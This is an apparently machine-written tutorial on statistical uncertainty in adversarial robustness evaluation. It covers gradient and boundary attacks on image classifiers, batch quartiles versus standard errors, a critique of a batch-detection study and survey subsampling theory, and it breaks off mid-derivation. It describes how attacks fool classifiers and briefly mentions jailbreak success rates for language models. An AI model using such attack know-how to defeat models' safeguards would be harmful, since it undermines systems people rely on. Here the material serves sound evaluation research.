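# Reporting uncertainty in adversarial robustness metrics with quantiles over test-set batches

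## How attacks are scored, and why one score is not enough

An adversarial attack deliberately alters the input of a machine learning model so that the model gives a wrong or unwanted output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign. An attacker then shifts each pixel's red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255, by at most 8 steps, in a pattern computed to mislead this model. A person still sees a stop sign, but the classifier now labels it a speed limit sign.

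Without the limit of 8 steps the exercise would be trivial, since the attacker could paste in a picture of a speed limit sign. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal condition. Take a natural input $x$ with correct label $y$, and a model $f$. An altered input $x'$ is adversarial if

$$D(x,x')\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x')\ne y,$$

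where $D$ measures the distance between the two inputs and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make. For images, $D$ is often the largest change to any single pixel value, so the stop sign attack has a budget of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition rests on an assumption that changes this small never alter what the picture shows, which makes any new label the model's mistake.

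### Three attacks

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, takes a single step. It uses the gradient of the model's loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) to find which way to move each pixel to increase the loss, then moves every pixel that way by the full budget $\varepsilon$: $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x),y))$. The method is fast, but Carlini and colleagues warn that its inventors never intended it as a strong test of robustness.

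Projected gradient descent, in the 2017 version by Madry and colleagues, takes many smaller steps of the same kind, usually from a random starting point near the original image. Whenever a step moves the image outside the budget, the method returns it to the nearest permitted point.

The boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues, also from 2017, uses no gradients and needs only the model's output label. It starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original image in random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. The final image is often about as close to the original as those found by the best gradient attacks, but finding it takes many more queries to the model.

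### Three ways of keeping score

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy as the share of data points that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. For $n$ test examples that is

$$R(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\ \text{for every}\ x'\ \text{with}\ D(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Nobody can try every $x'$. An evaluator runs some attack $a$ and counts the examples that the model still gets right:

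$$\hat R_a(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big].$$

When a paper reports a robust accuracy obtained with an attack, it is reporting this second quantity.

The attack success rate looks at the same outcome from the attacker's side. It is the share of attempted examples on which the attack reaches its goal, here a wrong label within the budget:

$$S_a(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))\ne y_i\ \text{and}\ D(x_i,a(x_i))\le\varepsilon\big].$$

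Papers differ on which $m$ examples count as attempted. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly before the attack and 45 after it. Robust accuracy is 45%. The attack's success rate is 55% if all 100 images count, and 50% if only the 90 that the model originally labeled correctly count.

The smallest successful perturbation drops the fixed budget and asks how far each input has to move before the model errs:

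$$d_i=\min\{D(x_i,x') : f(x')\ne y_i\}.$$

Evaluators usually report the mean or the median of these distances. An example survives a budget $\varepsilon$ exactly when $d_i>\varepsilon$, so one sorted list of distances gives the robust accuracy at every budget. A success rate at one budget is much less informative, because an attack can do well at one budget and poorly at another. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) complain in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that comparisons across papers are unreliable because some papers report success at a fixed budget while others report median distances.

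An attack rarely finds all of a model's failures. An adversarial example proves that the model can be fooled on that image, but if an attack finds none, a better attack might still succeed. On any given set of test examples, measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy ($\hat R_a\ge R$), and a measured success rate is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in general), even for networks with a single layer. Certified methods, which prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget, give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but it is often far below the true value.

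### One model, one attack, 43% and 52%

In an invented example, an evaluator tests one trained model against one attack with fixed settings. The model withstands the attack on 48% of the images in a very large pool. The evaluator draws 100 images at random from the pool and measures a robust accuracy of 43%. A colleague draws another 100 the same way and measures 52%. Neither has made a mistake. Random sampling alone produces a gap of nine points or more in over a fifth of such pairs.

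If the first score had come from an old defence and the second from a new one, the colleagues might have announced a nine-point improvement that did not exist. Anthropic makes similar comparisons between its models. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations, and that the company uses such results to help decide whether a model is ready for release.

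Statisticians describe this kind of wobble with the standard error: the standard deviation an estimate would show if one repeated the sampling many times. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ independently drawn examples it is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p=0.43$ and $n=100$ this comes to about 5 percentage points. Four times as many images would halve it.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. If we drew many samples and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, though any single interval either contains it or misses it. The most common method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives roughly 33% to 53% for the first sample and 42% to 62% for the second. Both ranges contain the true 48%.

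The 0.25 quantile of a list of numbers is the value with a quarter of the list at or below it, and other quantiles are defined the same way. The 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 quantiles are the quartiles, and the middle one is the median. If five samples gave 43%, 46%, 48%, 50% and 52%, the quartiles would be 46%, 48% and 50%, and the interquartile range, the distance from the lower quartile to the upper, would be 4 percentage points. Quartiles show how widely results scatter, whereas standard errors and confidence intervals show how far one estimate is likely to lie from the quantity it estimates. The two are easy to confuse because both appear as a score with a range beside it.

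### What can vary

In the invented case, only the images changed, but other things can change in a real evaluation. A run is one complete execution of an attack evaluation with one trained model and one set of random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Two runs on identical images can give different results because projected gradient descent may start from different points or the developer may have retrained the model.

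Attacks on language models add further sources of uncertainty. The attacker writes a prompt to elicit an answer the model should refuse, and the success rate is the share of prompts that work. The model usually generates its reply partly at random, and a judge, often another language model, labels the reply as harmful or not.

| What can vary | What it means | How an evaluator could see it |
|---|---|---|
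| Test examples | which images or prompts happen to be in the test set | draw other examples |
| The attack's random choices | starting points and trial steps within the attack | rerun the attack with new seeds |
| Training seed | the random choices made while training the model | train the model again |
| Sampled response | which of its possible replies a language model gives | sample several replies per prompt |
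| Judge | who or what labels a reply as a success | compare with human labels or a second judge |
| Strength of the attack | how many of the existing failures the attack can find | run a stronger or better adapted attack |

The random choice of images, seeds and sampled replies can push a score up or down. A weak attack, however, always makes the model look more robust than it is, and repeating the attack will not expose the error. The judge can introduce both kinds of error, because it can label individual replies inconsistently and can also be too strict or too lenient throughout.

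### What guidance has asked evaluators to report

The 2019 advice from Carlini and colleagues was mostly about attack strength. Their checklist includes stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, adapting the attack to the defence under test, reporting accuracy on unaltered inputs, and plotting success against the perturbation budget. It also includes checking that doubling the number of attack steps does not raise the success rate, and that an attack with no budget limit eventually succeeds on every example. They suggest using ten or more random starting points to find more adversarial examples, but they do not suggest reporting how much the results vary between starts. The checklist does not include reporting a standard error or an interval.

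That emphasis seems reasonable for the time. Most proposed defences soon turned out to have faulty evaluations, and the paper gives the example of a defence whose claimed accuracy of 99% falls to 80% under later attacks. On 10,000 independently drawn test images, the standard error of measured accuracy is at most half a percentage point, which hardly matters next to a nineteen-point error.

RobustBench, a standard leaderboard from Croce and colleagues, fixes the perturbation budget for each dataset and runs AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks that each try only the images the earlier ones failed to break. It excludes models whose predictions involve randomness, partly because their answers can change between runs. Each entry shows a single robust accuracy, along with the lowest value found by any other evaluation. In the paper's snapshot for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs,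 the top model scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% in the lowest other evaluation, and the runner-up scored 65.87%. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the gap of 0.02 percentage points between the top model's two scores is two images. The standard error of either model's score, taken as an estimate for similar images in general, is about 0.47 percentage points. The table omits standard errors, although an appendix shows how AutoAttack's result varies with the random seed for a few models.

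More recent guidance comes largely from the evaluation of language models and puts more emphasis on statistics. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language model benchmarks, makes eight recommendations, one of which is to use statistical methods to compare models. In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed the subject in two documents.

The first is NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST appears not to have issued a final version by early December. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors. The draft focuses on model capabilities, though its introduction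 says many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness.

The second document, NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, followed in February and bears more directly on the 43% and 52%. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Each needs its own interval. In the invented case, if the attack's seed is fixed and the model is deterministic, the first evaluator can repeat the test on the same 100 images and get 43% every time. The score has no sampling error when it describes only those images under that attack. The 5-point standard error applies when the score is used as an estimate for images in general. NIST's analysis of 22 language models on three benchmarks showed that the choice between the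 two kinds of accuracy can change a conclusion, because some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It asks evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart). It also recommends running several trials per test item and checking automated judges against human judgements on a representative sample. In December, Steunebrink's *How to Create a Benchmark* (2026) still listed missing statistical tests among the frequent flaws of widely used benchmarks for AI agents.

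The international guidance explicitly excludes red-team testing, the deliberate probing of a system for vulnerabilities, and the older advice on attacks does not cover uncertainty intervals. Anyone who wants to report a spread beside an attack's score therefore has to adapt a method from elsewhere. One of the easiest is to split the test set into batches and report the quartiles of the batch results.

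## Splitting a test set into batches and taking quartiles

The procedure needs only one attack on the test set at each perturbation budget. The evaluator attacks every example, divides the examples into groups afterwards, and scores each group as if it were a small test set of its own. These groups are the reporting batches. Step by step:

1. Fix the trained model, the attack, the attack's settings and random seed, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$.
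2. Attack all $n$ test examples and save the result for each one.
3. Split the examples into $K$ reporting batches of $b$ examples each, so that $K$ is about $n/b$.
4. Compute the metric separately on each batch.
5. Sort the $K$ batch results from lowest to highest.
6. Take the 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 quantiles of the sorted list.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 on the unaltered examples, and steps 2 and 4 to 6 at every other perturbation budget, keeping the same split throughout.

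The evaluator should also report the whole-set score, the metric computed once on all $n$ examples, because the median of the batch results can differ from it. On a graph with perturbation budget on the horizontal axis, the medians form a line and the outer quartiles form a band around it. For robust accuracy the extra work is trivial, since step 4 only counts results the evaluator has already saved.

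### An example with eight batches

Suppose an evaluator attacks 800 images and splits them at random into eight batches of 100. The model's batch accuracies under attack, from lowest to highest, are 41, 44, 46, 47, 49, 50, 52 and 55%.

The median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth values, at 48%. The lower quartile also falls between two values, and the software has to decide where. NumPy, a numerical library for the programming language Python, numbers the sorted values from 0 and by default looks at position $q(K-1)$ for the quantile $q$. With $q=0.25$ and $K=8$ that is position 1.75, three quarters of the way from 44 to 46:

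$$0.25\times 44+0.75\times 46=45.5.$$

The upper quartile is at position 5.25, a quarter of the way from 50 to 52, so it is 50.5. The interquartile range is therefore 5 percentage points. This range is not a margin of error for the whole-set score.

That score is 384 correct out of 800, or 48%. When a metric is a proportion and the batches are equal in size, the whole-set score equals the mean of the batch scores. Here it also happens to equal the median. If the best batch had scored 63% instead of 55%, the whole-set score would have been 49%, but the three quartiles would not have changed.

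### A study of attacked image batches

Venkatesh and Steinbach (2022) used this procedure in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Batches*, which they submitted to a workshop on adversarial machine learning. They wanted to tell whether someone had tampered with a batch of incoming images, using only the images and the classifier's training data. They were not measuring robust accuracy.

Venkatesh and Steinbach used three collections of 28 by 28 pixel images. MNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits, PathMNIST 107,180 pictures of tissue in nine classes, and OrganMNIST 58,850 abdominal CT images in eleven classes. They held out 2,100 images from MNIST, 5,359 from PathMNIST and 4,708 from OrganMNIST, and trained a small neural network on the rest of each collection. The networks reached accuracies of 99.2% on MNIST, 96% on PathMNIST and 99.1% on OrganMNIST. They then attacked the held-out images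 with the fast gradient sign method at 20 strengths between 0 and 1, and separately with the boundary attack.

The held-out images were split into batches of 100, and each metric was computed on every batch. The three quartiles of the batch values show the uncertainty. The images fill 21 batches for MNIST, 53 for PathMNIST and 47 for OrganMNIST, with 59 images left over from PathMNIST and 8 from OrganMNIST.

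### Density and coverage

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) introduced the two metrics to evaluate image generators. Density is meant to measure how realistic the generated images are, and coverage how much of the variety in the real images they reproduce.

Each image is a point in a space with one coordinate for every pixel value. Each training image has a sphere around it that is just large enough to reach its fifth-nearest neighbour among the other training images, so the spheres are smaller where training images are closer together. Density is the average number of spheres that contain each query image (an image under examination), divided by five. Coverage is the share of spheres that contain at least one query image.

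Suppose there are ten training images and two query images. One query image lies inside seven spheres and the other inside three, and two spheres contain both. Density is $(7+3)/(5\times 2)=1$. Coverage is 0.8 because eight of the ten spheres contain at least one query image.

In general, let $r_1,\dots,r_N$ be the training images, $q_1,\dots,q_M$ the query images, and $B_i$ the sphere around $r_i$ that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Then

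$$\text{density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[q_j\in B_i],\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{some } q_j\in B_i].$$

Density can exceed 1, while coverage always lies between 0 and 1. The formulas in the 2022 paper swap the two sample counts, $N$ and $M$, which looks like a printing error. The swapped formula would give a density of about 0.03 for clean MNIST, whereas Venkatesh and Steinbach report values close to 1.

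Naeem and colleagues also worked out what to expect when the query images come from the same distribution as the training images. The expected density is exactly 1. The expected coverage is

$$1-\frac{(N-1)(N-2)\cdots(N-k)}{(M+N-1)(M+N-2)\cdots(M+N-k)},$$

whatever the images look like. They recommended $k=5$ with 10,000 images on each side, which gives about 0.97. Venkatesh and Steinbach kept $k=5$ but had between 12 and 32 times as many training images as held-out ones, so even their untouched images cover only a minority of the spheres.

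### What the attacks did to the two metrics

Under the fast gradient sign method, small perturbations made the MNIST images look more typical of the training data. Density rose above its clean value of 0.997, returned to that value near $\varepsilon=0.38$, and kept falling. Coverage rose from 0.39 to a peak of 0.46 and fell back to its clean value near $\varepsilon=0.28$. On OrganMNIST, density similarly rose from 1.01 to 1.17, then dropped to 0.22 at the strongest setting. Coverage was 0.34 for clean images and ranged from 0.36 down to 0.003 under attack. On PathMNIST, density rose from 0.83 to 4.56, while coverage peaked sharply near $\varepsilon=0.18$.

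Venkatesh and Steinbach explain these curves geometrically. A small perturbation moves an image into a region where many spheres overlap, and a larger one moves it beyond that region. On PathMNIST, the strongly altered images instead gathered in one small region, where the classifier assigned most of them to a single class. Having many similar images in a dense region raises density and lowers coverage.

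They also mixed attacked images into untouched ones. The table gives their results for the boundary attack. The last column is for fully attacked sets, and the two ranges in it cover several batch sizes.

| Metric and dataset | 0% attacked | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density, MNIST | 1.007 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.11–0.22 |
| Density, PathMNIST | 0.83 | 3.00 | 4.92 | 7.91 | 10.12 |
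| Density, OrganMNIST | 1.01 | 1.41 | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.2–3.1 |
| Coverage, MNIST | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Coverage, PathMNIST | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Coverage, OrganMNIST | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The attack lowered density on MNIST and raised it on the two medical datasets, so a detector would have to check for changes in both directions. The PathMNIST density of 10.12 means that an attacked image fell inside about 50 spheres on average, compared with about four for a clean image.

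Venkatesh and Steinbach conclude from these mixtures, and from similar curves for the fast gradient sign method, that the metrics could flag a batch in which at least a quarter of the images are adversarial. Much of the pattern for density arises because density is an average over query images, so a half-and-half mixture has to land near the midpoint between the clean and attacked values. Whether anyone could detect the mixture depends on how much the metric varies across clean batches of the same size. The table has no interval to show whether a shift in PathMNIST coverage from 0.49 to 0.51 would stand out from that variation.

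### Problems with the evidence

The quartiles appear only as shaded bands in the figures, so a reader cannot look up how wide a band is at a given attack strength or check whether the clean and attacked bands overlap. The bands would also make a poor alarm threshold, because about half of all clean batches fall outside the clean interquartile range.

A narrower band also would not have helped where the curves cross. At $\varepsilon\approx 0.38$ the attacked MNIST images have the same density as the clean ones, so no interval can separate them. Coverage has already dropped below its clean value at that strength, so the two metrics together do better than either alone. Venkatesh and Steinbach write that both metrics differ noticeably from the clean values over the full range of strengths, but the crossing points in their own results contradict this.

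About half of those strengths are also too large to be of much interest, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any picture plain grey.

The reported clean coverage for MNIST is 0.39 in the experiments with the fast gradient sign method and 0.14 in those with the boundary attack. Clean images do not depend on the attack, so the same held-out set should give the same coverage. The formula from Naeem and colleagues gives 0.14 for 2,100 held-out images. Coverage grows with the number of query images, and the formula gives less than 0.01 for a batch of 100, so batching does not explain 0.39 either. Reaching 0.39 would take roughly 7,000 held-out images. The clean MNIST density also differs slightly (0.997 and 1.007), which suggests that the experiments used different splits of the data, but Venkatesh and Steinbach do not comment on the discrepancy. The formula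 agrees with the reported 0.34 for OrganMNIST, but it gives 0.23 for PathMNIST, less than half the reported 0.49, and that gap is also unexplained.

Later work has raised doubts about density. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) compared samples from two identical distributions and found that density had a large bias and spread with 10,000 samples or fewer. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) gives an example in which atypical real images inflate density, and proposes a version that limits the size of the spheres. Venkatesh and Steinbach had far more than 10,000 training images, so the 2023 result does not directly apply to their work. However, the inflation could affect their results, which is a reason to interpret a density of 10 cautiously.

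Two reviewers asked for harder tests, and both wanted results on CIFAR-10. One also suggested projected gradient descent, and the other asked for more recent attacks. Venkatesh and Steinbach replied that they considered their medical images comparable to CIFAR-10, that researchers had overfitted to the established benchmarks, and that the workshop did not require a particular dataset. They had chosen two attacks from opposite extremes, and computing time limited how many they could run.

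The reply is reasonable on variety, but it does not address an attacker who knows about the detector and searches for adversarial examples with ordinary density and coverage. Neither of the two attacks attempts this. The quartiles drew little comment. One reviewer found the main figure hard to read, and the response included an offer to add the word "quantiles" to its legend.

Splitting the test set into batches avoids the need for a standard error formula. This is useful for coverage, which has no simple formula because two query images in the same sphere count only once. Density is an average over query images, so an ordinary standard error would have worked. Plain accuracy also had a simpler method. The same year, Steinbach, Gernhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning State-of-the-Art with Uncertainties*, recommended the usual standard error formula for a proportion. With one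 training seed, it agreed well with the scatter they saw when they retrained image classifiers on 20 different splits of the data.

### Few followers

Researchers who evaluate attacks do not seem to have adopted batch quartiles since then. *AttackBench* (2024), a large comparison of gradient attacks, computes success rates over the entire CIFAR-10 test set and over one random subset of 5,000 ImageNet images. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) reports a single robust accuracy for each model at each query limit. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) reports only the average of each accuracy over five independent runs.

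Papers that do address random variation tend to repeat the whole experiment. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) used ten random seeds and a rank-sum test, which checks whether one group of results tends to be higher than another. The method most similar to batch quartiles is probably that of Lehmann and Paromau (2025), who propose in *Beyond Point Estimates* to report quantiles of a metric with a confidence interval for each quantile, but their values come from training a model repeatedly with different seeds, not from dividing up one test set.

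Two older practices are easy to mistake for this one. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports medians over individual images, not batches, such as a median perturbation size of 1.15 against 3.24 for an earlier attack on the same MNIST model. In the competition described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the organisers split their images into batches of 100, but only to share the computing among 100 virtual machines. Each batch had its own perturbation budget, so the scatter between batches would have reflected differences in both images and budget.

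### Choices to make and report

There is no convention for forming the batches, so an evaluator who uses batch quartiles has to explain how they formed them. Two people can get quite different bands from the same saved attack results.

Batch size is the most important choice when splitting the test set. A share computed on 100 images moves in steps of one percentage point, and one computed on 20 images moves in steps of five. Results from larger batches vary less, but there are fewer of them. Splitting the 2,100 held-out MNIST images into batches of 500 would give only four results, too few for a meaningful quartile. Lehmann and Paromau found that 10 to 25 repeated results are enough for useful statements about quantiles, and that quantiles near the middle are easier to estimate than those in the tails. By that standard, 21 batches of 100 images can support quartiles, but hardly a 5% or 95%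 quantile.

The order of the examples can matter nearly as much. LeCun, Cortes and Burges warn in *THE MNIST DATABASE* that the first 5,000 images of the standard test set are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000. Census Bureau employees wrote the easier digits, and high-school students wrote the harder ones. Suppose a model withstands an attack on 60% of the easy half and 40% of the hard half. If the evaluator splits the test set into 100 batches in its stored order, the quartiles are near 40% and 60%, and the median is near 50%, where there are hardly any batches. Shuffling first moves the quartiles to about 47% and 53%, although the whole-set score is 50% either way.

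Stored order is also the default in PyTorch, whose standard data-loading tool, *torch.utils.data* (2025), shuffles only if the user turns shuffling on. Random order with a published seed is the better default. If the stored order reflects a real grouping, such as the hospital each image came from, it makes more sense to report each group separately by name. In PathMNIST, for example, the official test set of 7,180 images comes from a different clinical centre than the other 100,000, according to *MedMNIST v2* (2021). Venkatesh and Steinbach pooled all the images and made a new split, so their figures do not show how the metrics behave on a centre absent from the training data.

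An evaluator can also balance the classes, giving every batch the same proportion of each. This narrows the band by removing the variation that comes from some batches containing more of the easy classes than others. If a model withstands the attack on 80% of the images in half the classes and 20% in the other half, the standard deviation of results for batches of 100 is about 5 points with plain shuffling and 4 with balanced classes. Both methods are valid, but a balanced band from one paper is not comparable with an unbalanced one from another. Venkatesh and Steinbach balanced the classes when they separated held-out from training images, but they do not say whether they did so for the batches of 100.

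Leftover examples are a smaller problem. OrganMNIST has 8 images left over after 47 full batches of 100, and PyTorch by default keeps them as a short final batch. A share computed on 8 images can only be a multiple of 12.5%, yet it would count as much in the quartiles as a share computed on 100. The evaluator can leave the 8 images out of the quartiles but keep them in the whole-set score, or add one to each of eight full batches.

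The steps above put each example in exactly one batch. An evaluator could instead draw a thousand overlapping random batches of 100 from the same 2,100 images, so that the quartiles depend less on one particular shuffle. But the thousand results would still come from only 2,100 images, and treating them as independent measurements would greatly overstate how much the evaluator knows.

Last comes the rule for quantiles that fall between two values. NumPy recommends nine rules, and three of them give these results for the eight invented batches:

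| Rule (NumPy's name) | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear (the default) | 45.5 | 48 | 50.5 | 5 |
| inverted_cdf | 44 | 47 | 50 | 6 |
| weibull | 44.5 | 48 | 51.5 | 7 |

On identical data, the widest range is 40% larger than the narrowest. Even specialists can confuse the rules. Lehmann and Paromau print the formula for the weibull rule but describe it as NumPy's default. The differences between rules usually shrink as the number of batches grows. With 21 batches, the default rule picks the 6th, 11th and 16th sorted values.

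All of this fits in a caption, which for the invented example could read: "Robust accuracy 48% on 800 images; quartiles 45.5, 48 and 50.5% over 8 disjoint batches of 100, shuffled with seed 0, classes not balanced, no images left over, linear interpolation."

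## What the width of the interval measures

The quartiles in that caption, 45.5% and 50.5%, describe single batches of 100 images. The score on all 800 images would vary much less from one test set to another. A short calculation gives the difference for metrics that average a separate result for each example, such as robust accuracy and attack success rate. Coverage and other metrics that are not averages can behave differently.

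### From one example to a batch

Let $z_i$ be 1 if the model withstands the attack on test example $i$ and 0 if not. Suppose these results are independent and have the same standard deviation $s$. If the model withstands the attack on a share $p$ of examples, then $s=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when $p$ is 50%.

A batch result is the average of $b$ of these values. The variances of independent values add up, so the sum has variance $bs^2$. Dividing the sum by $b$ divides its variance by $b^2$ and leaves $s^2/b$. The standard deviation of a batch result is the square root of that:

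$$\mathrm{SD}_{\text{batch}}=\frac{s}{\sqrt b}.$$

Averages of many independent values roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, unless almost all the values are the same. The quartiles of a normal distribution lie 0.6745 standard deviations on either side of the mean, so the interquartile range is twice that:

$$\mathrm{IQR}\approx 1.349\,\frac{s}{\sqrt b}.$$

The same reasoning applied to all $n=Kb$ examples gives the standard error of the whole-set score:

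$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\approx\frac{\mathrm{IQR}}{1.349\sqrt K}.$$

Take 2,100 test images, the number Venkatesh and Steinbach held out from MNIST, and a robust accuracy of 50%. With batches of 100, the standard deviation of a batch result is $0.5/\sqrt{100}$, or 5 percentage points, and the interquartile range is about 6.7 points. The standard error of the whole-set score is $0.5/\sqrt{2100}$, or 1.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2.1 points. Other batch sizes change the band and leave the precision of the score alone:

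| Batch size $b$ | Batches $K$ | Interquartile range (points) | Whole-set standard error (points) | 95% confidence interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 9.5 | 1.1 | ±2.1 |
| 100 | 21 | 6.7 | 1.1 | ±2.1 |
| 300 | 7 | 3.9 | 1.1 | ±2.1 |

Two papers could report the same attack on the same model and the same images, one with a 9.5-point band and the other with a 3.9-point band. The second result would look more precise, although the only difference is the evaluator's choice of $b$.

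A reader who mistakes the band for a 95% confidence interval may overestimate or underestimate the interval's width, depending on the number of batches. The confidence interval here is 4.3 points wide. The band is wider than that with 21 batches and narrower with seven. The two widths would be equal somewhere between eight and nine batches, for any value of $s$.

### How survey statisticians rescale the spread

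Survey researchers have long split samples to see how much the subsamples disagree, always to find how precise the estimate from the whole sample was. Deming (1961), in *Design of a Replicated Sample to Measure the Change in Value*, describes a manufacturer that wanted to know how much the value of its inventory had changed over a year. From a list of about 20,000 parts, Deming sampled 2,115 in ten subsamples, each designed to estimate the total change. All ten included the 395 most valuable parts. The ten estimates ranged from \$850,000 to \$1,288,000 and averaged \$1,085,000.

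Deming divided the distance from the lowest estimate to the highest, \$438,000, by ten to get the standard error of the average, \$43,800. This works because ten values from a normal distribution span about 3.08 standard deviations on average, and the standard error of their mean is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16. The product of 3.08 and 3.16 is close to ten. He could also have used quartiles. The ten estimates have an interquartile range of about \$175,000 by NumPy's default rule, and dividing that by $1.349\sqrt{10}$ gives a standard error of \$41,000. Reporting the \$175,000 itself as the estimate's margin of error would have made the survey look much less precise than it was.

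*On the Correction of Mathematical Bias by Use of Replicated Designs* (Deming, 1963) traces replicated designs to the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, who called them interpenetrating networks of samples, and to a simplified version that John Tukey showed Deming in 1949. *On large-scale sample surveys* (Mahalanobis, 1944) describes the kind of work that called for such methods, a survey of jute growing across 60,000 square miles of Bengal that had a margin of error of about 2% and cost a fifteenth as much as a full census.

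In those designs the statistician draws each subsample separately. An evaluator who cuts up an existing test set is using a close relative, the random group method. Philip McCarthy set it out in the National Center for Health Statistics' *Replication* (1966). The statistician divides $n$ observations at random into $K$ equal groups, computes the mean $\bar z_k$ of each, and estimates the variance of the overall mean $\bar z$ as

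$$\hat V=\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\bar z_k-\bar z)^2.$$

The factor $K-1$ turns the sum into the variance of the group results, and the extra $K$ does the rescaling. Squared deviations from $K$ groups were much quicker to compute than squared deviations from $n$ observations, which mattered in 1966. The method also lets statisticians avoid the variance formulas for complicated survey designs, which is still an advantage. The US Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics use random groups in many economic surveys. *Random Group Variance Estimators for Survey Data with Random Hot Deck* (Shao and Tang, 2011) apparently gave the first published proof, for estimated totals, that the variance estimate converges to the correct value as the sample and the number of groups grow.

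Quantiles entered the theory later. Politis and Romano (1994), in *Large Sample Confidence Regions Based on Subsamples under Minimal Assumptions*, showed how to build confidence intervals from the values a statistic takes on small parts of the data, after "an appropriate normalization" of those values. Politis, Romano and Wolf (1999), in *On the Asymptotic Theory of Subsampling*, spell out the steps. Write $\hat\theta_n$ for the score on the whole set and $\hat\theta_{b,k}$ for the score on batch $k$. For an average, the procedure is:

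1. Compute $\sqrt b\,(\hat\theta_{b,k}-\hat\theta_n)$ for every batch.
2. Find the quantiles $c(q)$ of these scaled deviations.
3. Divide them by $\sqrt n$ and subtract them from the whole-set score.

For a confidence level of $1-\alpha$ the interval is

$$\left[\hat\theta_n-\frac{c(1-\alpha/2)}{\sqrt n},\ \ \hat\theta_n-\frac{c(\alpha/2)}{\sqrt n}\right].$$

The upper quantile sets the lower end of the interval. If batch scores tend to exceed the whole-set score by some amount, the whole-set score probably exceeds the true score by a proportionate amount, so it has to be corrected downward.

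In the example with eight batches, the quartiles lie 2.5 points below and above the whole-set score of 48%. Multiplying 2.5 by $\sqrt{100/800}$ gives 0.88, so the band from 45.5% to 50.5% becomes an interval from 47.1% to 48.9%. This is a 50% confidence interval, since quartiles enclose the middle half. A 95% interval would need the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, which eight batches are too few to estimate.

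The theory requires $b$ to be large, but small compared with $n$. Each batch is then a sample from the same source as the full test set, and the distribution of its errors, once rescaled, should have a similar shape to that of the full set's errors. Politis and colleagues work mainly with all possible subsets of size $b$, but in a remark they show that disjoint blocks, which correspond exactly to reporting batches, are also valid, though noisier. With $K$ disjoint blocks, the estimated share of results below any given value has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$. For 21 batches, this allows a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points, so the value reported as the lower quartile might really be the 15% or the 35% quantile.

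### How noisy the quartiles are

The band has an error of its own. For $K$ results from a normal distribution, the standard error of the interquartile range is approximately 1.57 standard deviations divided by $\sqrt K$. Putting in $s/\sqrt b$ for the standard deviation gives

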